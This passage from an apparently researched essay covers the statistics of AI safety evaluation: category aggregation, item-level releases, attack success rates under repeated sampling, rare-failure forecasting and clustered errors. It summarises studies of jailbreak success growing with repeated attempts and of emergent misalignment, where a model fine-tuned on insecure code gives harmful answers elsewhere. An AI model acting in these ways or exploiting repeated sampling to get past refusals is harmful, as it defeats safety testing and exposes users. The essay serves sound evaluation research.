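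Mixing categories may also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall ability, 13 items still gave significantly different results for the two developers. When they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one item did. Averaging across categories may have created the other differences. But matching by category could also have hidden real differences between developers, as the researchers acknowledge, because the category abilities are estimated from the same items being tested. The sample of 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models is too small to settle which explanation is right.

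### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies the same kind of analysis to 16 benchmarks at once. It uses results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions, without any information about what each benchmark is meant to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly scores on some of the safety benchmarks correlate with each dimension, ignoring the sign.

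| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic content | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous technical knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Scores on BBQ and WMDP track reasoning far more closely than safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by confusing the two. WMDP rewards models for not supplying dangerous knowledge, so better reasoners tend to score lower. A model that reasons badly will therefore tend to look biased on BBQ and safe on WMDP. Neither the "bias" rate nor the "dangerous knowledge" rate measures the model's intentions.

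Ai2 also found that HarmBench's standard and contextual items align with safety, while its copyright items align more with reasoning. The Stanford leaderboard data showed the same main division with a different pool of models. The memory explanation could apply here too, if models that reason better also remember more text. The two dimensions are less surprising, since Ai2 chose six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, and it warns that another selection could produce other dimensions. All the models in its analysis date from March 2025 or earlier.

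Labels can also fail for whole benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* lists five benchmarks as tests of harm refusal, but they are spread across all three of the paper's factors.

### Redrawing the categories

The main objection to category rates is that designers choose the categories, and different boundaries would give different results. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the observation to 1934 and the name to 1979. Merging small areas or splitting large ones can change the results (the scale effect), and so can redrawing the boundaries while keeping roughly the same number of areas (the zoning effect).

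Wong's example is Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents were non-white in the 2000 census. Averaging the percentages for each area, with every area counted equally, gives 72% for census tracts and 56% for zip codes. The correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents also changes, from 0.28 across the city's 433 block groups to 0.32 across its 188 larger tracts.

Prompts are even easier to regroup than neighborhoods, because a category doesn't have to be a connected area on a map. For example, a hypothetical test might have 360 prompts with one response each.

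| Subject | Prompts | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment scams | 100 | 6 (6%) |
| Phishing | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Malware | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Harassment | 100 | 12 (12%) |

Phishing is a fraud that people commit with computers, so a designer could reasonably put it under fraud or under cybercrime.

| Category | Phishing counted as fraud | Phishing counted as cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 24 / 160 = **15%** | 6 / 100 = 6% |
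| Cybercrime | 8 / 100 = 8% | 26 / 160 = **16%** |
| Harassment | 12 / 100 = 12% | 12 / 100 = 12% |

Fraud goes from the worst category to the best and cybercrime does the reverse, though no response has changed and the micro-average is 12.2% both times. A developer who reads only one version may assign the work to the wrong team. The number of categories matters too. When phishing has its own category, its 30% rate makes the weakness obvious. If the designer merges everything except harassment into "online crime", the merged rate is 12.3%, which hides the weakness because it is almost the same as the rate for harassment.

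Evaluators can reduce this problem by fixing the categories before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose boundaries that flatter a model. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for disparities without settling whether they are real. They think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory. An evaluator who finds the phishing problem by dividing the results in many ways has a good lead, but should test it on new prompts, especially because rates in small categories are noisy.

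Evaluators can also check whether the items in a category behave alike. The HarmBench study assigned items to categories in advance, tested whether estimating a separate ability for each category improved predictions, and examined the correlations between those abilities. Two categories with a correlation near 1 could be merged with little loss. The study then searched each category for items on which equally able models from different developers still differed. Cybercrime had the most, with two or four among its 67 items, depending on the method.

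These checks can rule out bad categories, but they don't always identify the best ones, so the choice has to depend partly on how the rates will be used. The seven harm domains beat the three types of request by only 0.003 in log-loss, about half the standard deviation between splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types because they need 324 fewer fitted quantities. A developer looking for something to fix would probably still want the seven domains, since a team of specialists can work on requests about chemical weapons but hardly on "standard requests".

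When several groupings are defensible, evaluators can publish results for more than one. Wong describes repeating the same analysis with different boundaries and reporting the range of results. In the invented test, the range would be 6% to 15% for fraud and 8% to 16% for cybercrime. A careful reader who saw ranges that wide would examine the phishing prompts. HarmBench already has two sets of labels, so reporting results by both would take almost no extra work.

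### From a category rate to one prompt

Suppose a category has $n$ prompts and prompt $j$ has a long-run failure rate of $q_j$. The category's rate is the average

$$p_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j$$

The category failure rate $p_c$ is the chance of an unsafe response to a prompt drawn at random from the category. It also caps the share of prompts with a failure rate of at least $t$ at $p_c / t$. In a category with a 2% failure rate, at most 4% of the prompts can fail half the time or more.

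Readers can infer very little about a particular prompt from its category's failure rate because, as with any average, a few prompts may account for most of the failures. In the invented test, the failure rate for fraud is 15% when the category includes phishing, but it is 6% for the scam prompts and 30% for the phishing prompts.

A well-validated category has the same limitation. The checks on HarmBench test whether items depend on the same ability, but items that do can still differ widely in difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is 2 would pass an item of difficulty −1 about 95% of the time and an item of difficulty 3 about 27% of the time.

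Ai2 measured how much a group average leaves out by predicting how models would do on held-out questions. Predictions that assumed a model would do about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall were right for 70% of the questions, while predictions that also used each question's properties were right for 79%. But the benchmark average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out questions.

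## The case for analysing single prompts and responses

Item-level data are the records from which an average is calculated: each prompt, the model's response and the judge's label. Some researchers want evaluators to publish these records along with the average, so that a reader who cares about one kind of request can look up the prompts most like it.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) argues that averages make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. One of its examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, but if it also saw the individual cases, it would probably use both. The paper recommends that evaluators break results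 down by relevant features, explain how they aggregated them, and release all the test items with every system's result on each. It cites a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should publish item-level data by default. Their archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One of its tests is meant to measure basic deduction by asking which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped the items by how models did on them, the groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly: one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". A model's score therefore depends partly on which animals it tends to name, which nobody could have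 learned from the total score.

Safety tests can have similar problems. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had used to compare attacks on models. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Another ten are about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and wouldn't in two. The original study had reported an attack success rate of over 80% in that category, despite OpenAI's ban. A reader has to see the prompts to know that this rate is weak evidence that the models break the policy.

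### What publication costs

The usual objection to publishing test prompts is contamination. A developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then do well on the test without being safer elsewhere. *Position* (2026), an earlier version of the OpenEval paper, responds to researchers who want to stop posting test data as plain text. It argues that secrecy widens the gap between the owners of closed resources and everyone else, and that published items help outsiders detect contamination. The later version also accepts compromises, such as holding back some items, checking who gets access, or delaying release.

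The compromises are more convincing than the argument about detection, because finding out that a model has trained on a test doesn't repair the test. Safety data also carry a risk that most other test data don't, since an unsafe response may contain dangerous instructions. An evaluator could publish the judge's label for such a response and withhold the text.

Privacy also rules out some releases, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for tests that use real conversations. The extra work seems a smaller obstacle. Annotating every item takes a lot of labor, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the evaluator has already generated the responses, so most of the remaining work is converting and checking files.

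Observed failure rates are even noisier for single prompts than for small categories. With one response to a prompt, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, so an evaluator studying single prompts needs many responses to each.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose we test two systems on the same 100 prompts. System 1 fails 1% of the time on each prompt. System 2 always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 99. Both systems have an average failure rate of 1%, but System 2 doesn't fail at that rate on any single prompt.

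For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. If users send a million messages, spread evenly over the 100 prompts, either system will produce about 10,000 unsafe responses. A test with one response per prompt may not reveal the difference, since System 2 will fail exactly once and System 1 has a 37% chance of doing the same. Ten responses per prompt make the difference obvious, because System 2 will fail ten times on one prompt, while System 1 will fail about ten times across nine or ten prompts.

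Repeated attempts separate the systems further. Let $p$ be a prompt's failure rate, so that the chance of a safe response is $1-p$. If attempts are independent, which real ones may not be, the chance of $k$ safe responses in a row is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is everything else:

$$F(p,k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this comes to 63%. After 100 attempts at each prompt, about 63 of System 1's prompts will have failed at least once, compared with one of System 2's. A persistent attacker would therefore prefer System 1. A user who needs the one bad prompt is much worse off with System 2, but System 2's developer knows exactly what to fix.

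The same formula shows what happens between these extremes. Across $n$ prompts with failure rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and an average of $\bar p$, the expected share that fail at least once is

$$A(k) = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The inequality holds because $(1-p)^k$ curves upward as a function of $p$, so spreading out the failure rates raises the average of $(1-p)^k$. Putting a benchmark's average failure rate into the single-prompt formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of prompts that will fail. System 1 reaches that limit of 63%, and System 2 is far below it.

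### An exponential law for each prompt and a power law for the average

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this formula to explain a puzzle. Other researchers had given models many tries at mathematics problems, and had made many attempts to get models to comply with harmful prompts. In both cases the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts:

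$$-\log A(k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the test. For harmful prompts, the attacker succeeds when the model fails, so $A(k)$ has the same meaning as before. The quantity $-\log A(k)$ is close to the share of prompts that haven't yet failed when that share is small.

For a single prompt, $-\log F(p,k)$ should instead follow an exponential law. When $(1-p)^k$ is small, $-\log F(p,k)$ is approximately $(1-p)^k$, so each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor, $1-p$. Under a power law, the number of attempts has to double to shrink it by a fixed factor, so progress slows. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 HarmBench prompts and found that individual problems and prompts followed the exponential law, even where the average followed the power law.

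This happens because prompts have different failure rates. The table shows the share of prompts that have not failed yet in two invented sets, both with an average failure rate of 50%.

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails half the time | Failure rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% |

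In the right-hand column, the prompts with high failure rates fail within the first few attempts. The remaining prompts are increasingly those that rarely fail, so the average changes more slowly even though no prompt's own failure rate has changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the prompts that almost never fail. Let $f(p)$ be the density of failure rates across prompts, meaning how thickly prompts are packed around each value of $p$. If, for some positive constants $C$ and $b$,

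$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1} \quad \text{near } p = 0,$$

then for large $k$

$$-\log A(k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers and only contributes a constant here. A second theorem proves the converse under mild conditions, so the average follows a power law if, and essentially only if, the density of failure rates is itself a power law near zero. A smaller $b$ means more prompts with tiny failure rates and a slower approach to the point where every prompt has failed.

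The main step of the proof is short. The share of prompts that haven't failed after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over all of them. For large $k$ only small values of $p$ contribute, and there $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

For the evenly spread rates in the table, $C$ and $b$ are both 1, so the share should fall roughly as $1/k$, and it does.

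For one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate rose faster than any power law would allow. Every prompt had failed at least once within the permitted number of attempts, so the model lacked the prompts that almost never fail, which slow the rise for the other models. The rate could also rise more slowly than a power law. If a tenth of the prompts could never fail, $A(k)$ would level off at 90%, however many attempts were made. No finite test can fully distinguish such prompts from those that fail very rarely.

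The theorem also allows an evaluator to predict the effect of many more attempts by fitting the distribution of per-prompt failure rates, instead of extending the curve of averages. A prompt with a failure rate below one in the number of responses sampled will often show no failures. The method uses the number of prompts with no observed failures rather than treating each of their rates as zero. On synthetic data with a known answer, Schaeffer and colleagues cut the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten, or equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. Outsiders can use this method only if the evaluator releases results for each prompt.

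### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate counts goals met, so the number of attempts at each goal is part of its definition. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing such rates is meaningful when two conditions hold: the quantities the rates estimate are worth comparing, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

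Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for an established one. The established method got one response per harmful prompt, while the new method got 392 and essentially needed only one of them to succeed. If an attack succeeds on a prompt only 1% of the time, the formula above gives it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The gap between 0.31 and 0.89 may therefore come largely from the number of attempts, so we can't tell from it which method works better.

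Chouldechova and colleagues also retested the 160 prompts with the dubious political questions. The original study had taken one response to each unmodified prompt from Llama 2 7B and found a success rate of 0.31. They took 50 responses to each, with settings that made the output more random, and the rate rose to 0.83. The best specialised attack in the original study reached 0.88, and most others were below 0.6. The judges were different, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. But researchers who propose a new attack and count its best result out of 50 should at least show that it beats the best of 50 responses to the unmodified prompt.

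The average success rate over single responses can also stay the same while the rates for individual prompts change. In another experiment, the researchers collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. As they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose.

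An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 never do. The failure rate for a single response is 20%, and 20% of prompts fail at least once in 49 attempts. Now suppose that the first 20 prompts fail 84% of the time and the other 80 fail 4% of the time. The failure rate for a single response is still 20%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would see no change, but about 89% of prompts now fail at least once in 49 attempts.

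Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because judges make mistakes on individual responses. If a system's true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of each system's responses. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, the measured rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. The systems are equally safe, and even the judge's accuracy is the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each system, which again requires the individual responses. They had to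 run new experiments for their own paper because reanalysing logged data wasn't enough.

### What repeated sampling has found

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, change their response to the same harmful prompt. Each model answered 876 prompts 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, responses to the same prompt received different labels for 18% to 28% of prompts.

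Some of these flips are only between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen merged the "partial" label with one of the other two, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label it was merged with. Inconsistent labelling by the judge also caused some flips. Among the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response five times at temperature 0, the judge gave mixed labels for nine. But it did so for only one prompt in 643 on Llama 3.1 8B's identical responses, so judge noise can't account for most of that model's instability.

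Lower temperatures reduce the problem but don't remove it. At temperature 0, where a model is supposed to pick its most likely word every time, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped within five responses, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

A flip rate, like an attack success rate, depends on the number of responses. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of flipping within five responses, 18% within 20 and 63% within 100. Larsen's flip rates for five responses at one temperature and for 20 responses across four temperatures are therefore different quantities, and neither is a fixed property of a model.

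The average flip rate also hides large differences between prompts. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the groups are rough, but copyright also differed from the other categories in the HarmBench analyses. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that these models respond inconsistently to a quarter of self-harm requests.

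Larsen's advice on sample size deserves some caution. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and three responses matched it 95% of the time. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test. A prompt that gets six unsafe responses out of 20 counts as safe by majority, although a user who sends it has a 30% chance of getting one. Three responses may be enough to find the majority label, but they are far too few to estimate that chance.

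*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models at temperature 0, with 100 responses to each of 90 prompts. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures than in a test with three responses per prompt. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), concludes that tests with few responses systematically underestimate how often models fail.

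That conclusion confuses the share of prompts with at least one failure with the average failure rate. The share must rise as responses accumulate, because a prompt that has failed once can't become failure-free again, so a test with few responses underestimates the number of prompts that can fail. The average failure rate has no such tendency, and one response per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time will show a failure in 10% of such tests. Broadwater is more careful in the other paper, explaining that the estimate from one response is already an average over prompts and that it shifts and then settles as responses are added.

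The companion paper's data better show how failures are spread. With three responses per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had the same 14.4% failure rate, only about 63% would have had none. The pairs with at least one failure failed 79% of the time on average, so the results look more like System 2 than System 1.

Three safe responses to a prompt are very little evidence about its failure rate. A prompt that fails 63% of the time would still produce three safe responses in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 safe responses, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Under Broadwater's broad definition, which includes incoherent text, GPT-OSS-20B had a failure rate of 7.8%, but only 1.3% of its responses were harmful.

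### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even 100 responses per prompt won't reveal a failure that happens once in a million messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from the prompts that came closest to failing in a much smaller test. They estimate each prompt's chance $p$ of producing the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

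$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a higher chance. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions $\log S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, when $\psi$ is large. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$, and convert the score back to a probability.

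Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a failure rate of at least 0.1% and the single worst prompt has a rate of 1%. Going from the worst in a hundred to the worst in a thousand multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds, where $p$ is the failure rate. If this pattern continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will do the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a forecast failure rate of 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 a rate of 13%. The average failure rate in the test contains almost none of this information.

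Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

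They also forecast the chance that at least one response is harmful when a model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$R = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, no single prompt would look dangerous, but $R$ is 63%, as it was for 100 attempts at 1%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk was high even where every individual prompt had a low risk. A developer who searches only for bad prompts to fix would miss this kind of risk.

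The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If they don't, a forecast can be wrong even when it fits the highest scores well. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried this type of forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each prompt by the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest score in deployment was too low for all eleven models. According to the paper, this can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also found, across twelve models, that estimates of rare behavior vary substantially with the distribution of prompts.

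Other researchers try to measure a single prompt with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered, less safe version of the model and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered version gives a certain harmful response 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The altered version produces enough harmful responses for the evaluator to measure a rate that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of samples.

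### From single cases to the whole

People who study single cases can make the opposite mistake and assume that other cases look the same. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, often serves as a kind of "existence proof". One unsafe response refutes a claim that a model never gives one. If the harm is severe enough, that response may be all the evidence a developer needs to add a safeguard. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens. A tester who found the one bad prompt for System 2 would see the system fail on it every time, and could easily conclude that the system is hopeless even though its overall failure rate is 1%.

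A deliberate search makes the cases even less representative. Jones and colleagues point out that testers who optimise prompts to produce a failure may find one too rare to occur in practice. The testers may also search in the wrong place and miss failures that ordinary users will meet.

The atomistic fallacy, the reverse of the ecological fallacy, is inferring a relation between groups from a relation between individuals. Larsen's results give an example. Within each of the four models, the prompts that the model complied with more often were also less stable. Applying this pattern to whole models would rank Gemma 3 12B as less stable than Qwen 3 8B, which is the wrong order. Gemma complied fully in about 7% of its responses and was the most stable of the four, while Qwen complied in about 1% and tied for the least stable. Four models are too few to establish a general relation between compliance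 and stability across models in either direction.

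## The case for modelling all levels together

An evaluator who studied only prompts, or only whole models, would have missed one of Larsen's two findings about compliance and stability. Some researchers conclude that evaluators can study all the levels together instead of picking one unit. Evaluators would keep every response, record which prompt, category and AI model it came from, and fit one statistical model that estimates the variation at every level. The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this, and argues that conventional methods ignore the levels and so lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate what AI models can do.

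### Independent observations

Ten responses to one prompt all depend on its wording, subject and difficulty, so after reading a few of them an evaluator can often guess the rest. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence about how a model treats harmful requests is an example of what the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called pseudoreplication.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described a similar mistake in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about the language in general, using statistics that accounted for variation between people but not between words. Safety evaluators repeat the mistake if they test 60 prompts, draw a conclusion about harmful requests in general, and report a margin of error that covers only the randomness in the model's responses.

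The design effect measures how much information the repeats lose. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of the cultural values that language models express, trace it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For $m$ responses to each prompt,

$$D = 1 + r(m-1)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect $D$ gives the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information about the average as single responses to about 182 different prompts. Collecting more responses to the same 100 prompts would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent responses can never exceed 200.

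When each response is either safe or unsafe, $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(p_j)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the prompts' failure rates $p_j$, and $\bar p$ is their average. Systems 1 and 2 in the previous section both failed 1% of the time, but $r$ is 0 for System 1 and 1 for System 2. In Anthropic's coding test, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points at $r = 0.5$, compared with 2.3 at $r = 0$ and 7.4 at $r = 1$.

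Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how many responses per prompt are worth collecting when the prompts' rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes $r$ one third. Compared with one response per prompt, two cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

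All this concerns what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the tested prompts, so every repeat counts in full and the usual standard error is too large. The margins of error for the two measures can move in opposite directions. If six prompts caused all the failures in Anthropic's test, the 610 responses would determine the failure rate on the 61 tested prompts almost exactly, but would be least informative about other prompts.

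### Clustered standard errors

A cluster is a set of observations that aren't independent, such as the responses to one prompt or the prompts in one family. Evaluators often don't know $r$, and clusters may differ in size. Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that works directly from the scores:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j$$

$SE$ is the ordinary standard error for $n$ independent scores, and $d_i$ is the difference between score $i$ and the overall average. The sum includes each pair of scores from the same cluster once. A pair increases the error when both scores are on the same side of the average and reduces it when they are on opposite sides.

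Suppose a test has 20 scenarios with ten conversations each, and the model always fails in two scenarios and never in the other 18. The failure rate is 10%, and the ordinary standard error for 200 conversations is 2.1 points. Including the pairs of conversations within each scenario raises it to 6.7 points, the same as for 20 independent cases. The formula uses the agreement measured in the data, so ten identical results from one scenario count as one. If conversations within a scenario agreed less, the standard error would fall between the two figures.

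Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates each mathematics problem into several languages. The last column converts the inflation into an equivalent number of independent questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
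|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but provides nearly three times as much information about the average score. If an evaluator ignored how DROP's questions are grouped by passage, a "95%" confidence interval would contain the true score only about 48% of the time.

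### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average score. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. In the example with 20 scenarios, the interval would run from −3% to 23%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with a known success rate. They generated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

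The normal interval is least useful when a test finds no failures, as safety tests often do. For 0 failures in 20 responses, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 responses could prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 16%. A simple Bayesian interval gives nearly the same range. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before the test, and update it with the data.

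With few observations of clustered data, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered version reached its stated coverage. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached it at every sample size. The comparison favored that method because the simulated data came from the same model and priors it assumed. In further simulations where the priors didn't match the data, its coverage was still generally at least as high as the normal interval's.

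The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and both papers treat accounting for clusters as essential. The gap between 92.5% and 95% is minor compared with the error from ignoring that DROP's questions are grouped by passage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods but concedes that one of its own recommendations is evidence for the Bayesian side. It considers the common practice of reporting no uncertainty at all a far greater risk.

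For safety tests, though, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the number of clusters matters and is often small. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, statistical tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Anthropic's test on influence operations has 16 scenarios.

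### Eight questions behind 5,200 responses

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this effect in a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper uses the prompt as the unit of statistical inference, and its appendix shows how much difference this choice makes.

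One experiment produced 5,200 judged responses to eight questions. If responses to the same question always agreed, treating the 5,200 as independent would make the standard error about 25 times too small. A second experiment produced 2,100 responses to 83 prompts, and a third produced 670 responses to 52. A set of 195 test items contained 75 different prompts, because some items repeated a question with another pair of sample answers.

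The choice of unit can also determine whether a difference appears statistically significant. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on bad data from four subjects, and 41.0% of the time after training on only two of them, code and finance. If we treat responses as independent, with 670 on each side, the 14-point gap is more than five standard errors, and a reader could conclude that narrower training is more dangerous. If we use prompts as the unit, with 52 on each side, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, and Nadaf draws no conclusion from it. Comparing the two results prompt by prompt might have been more precise, but the study hadn't kept the individual judgements.

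The same problem affects one of the paper's own claims. Nadaf tested whether an attempt to edit out the misalignment had a selective effect, and decided in advance to treat any effect within 0.4 standard deviations of zero as negligible. Using all 195 items, the 95% interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, just inside that range. If the 75 prompts are the real units and repeated items add no information, the interval widens by a factor of 1.6, to roughly −0.48 to 0.28, and extends below the range. Nadaf therefore makes only the weaker claim that the test didn't detect an effect.

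The averages change as well. In another experiment, Nadaf altered the original model's internal activity to induce misalignment and collected 700 responses. The misalignment rate was 45.4% when every prompt had equal weight and 50.4% when every response did. The two rates could differ because eight prompts had 50 responses each and the other 75 had four. Including answers close to the subject of the narrow training raised the rate to 58.3%. Stronger interventions produced more misalignment under all three ways of counting, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

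### Mixed-effects models

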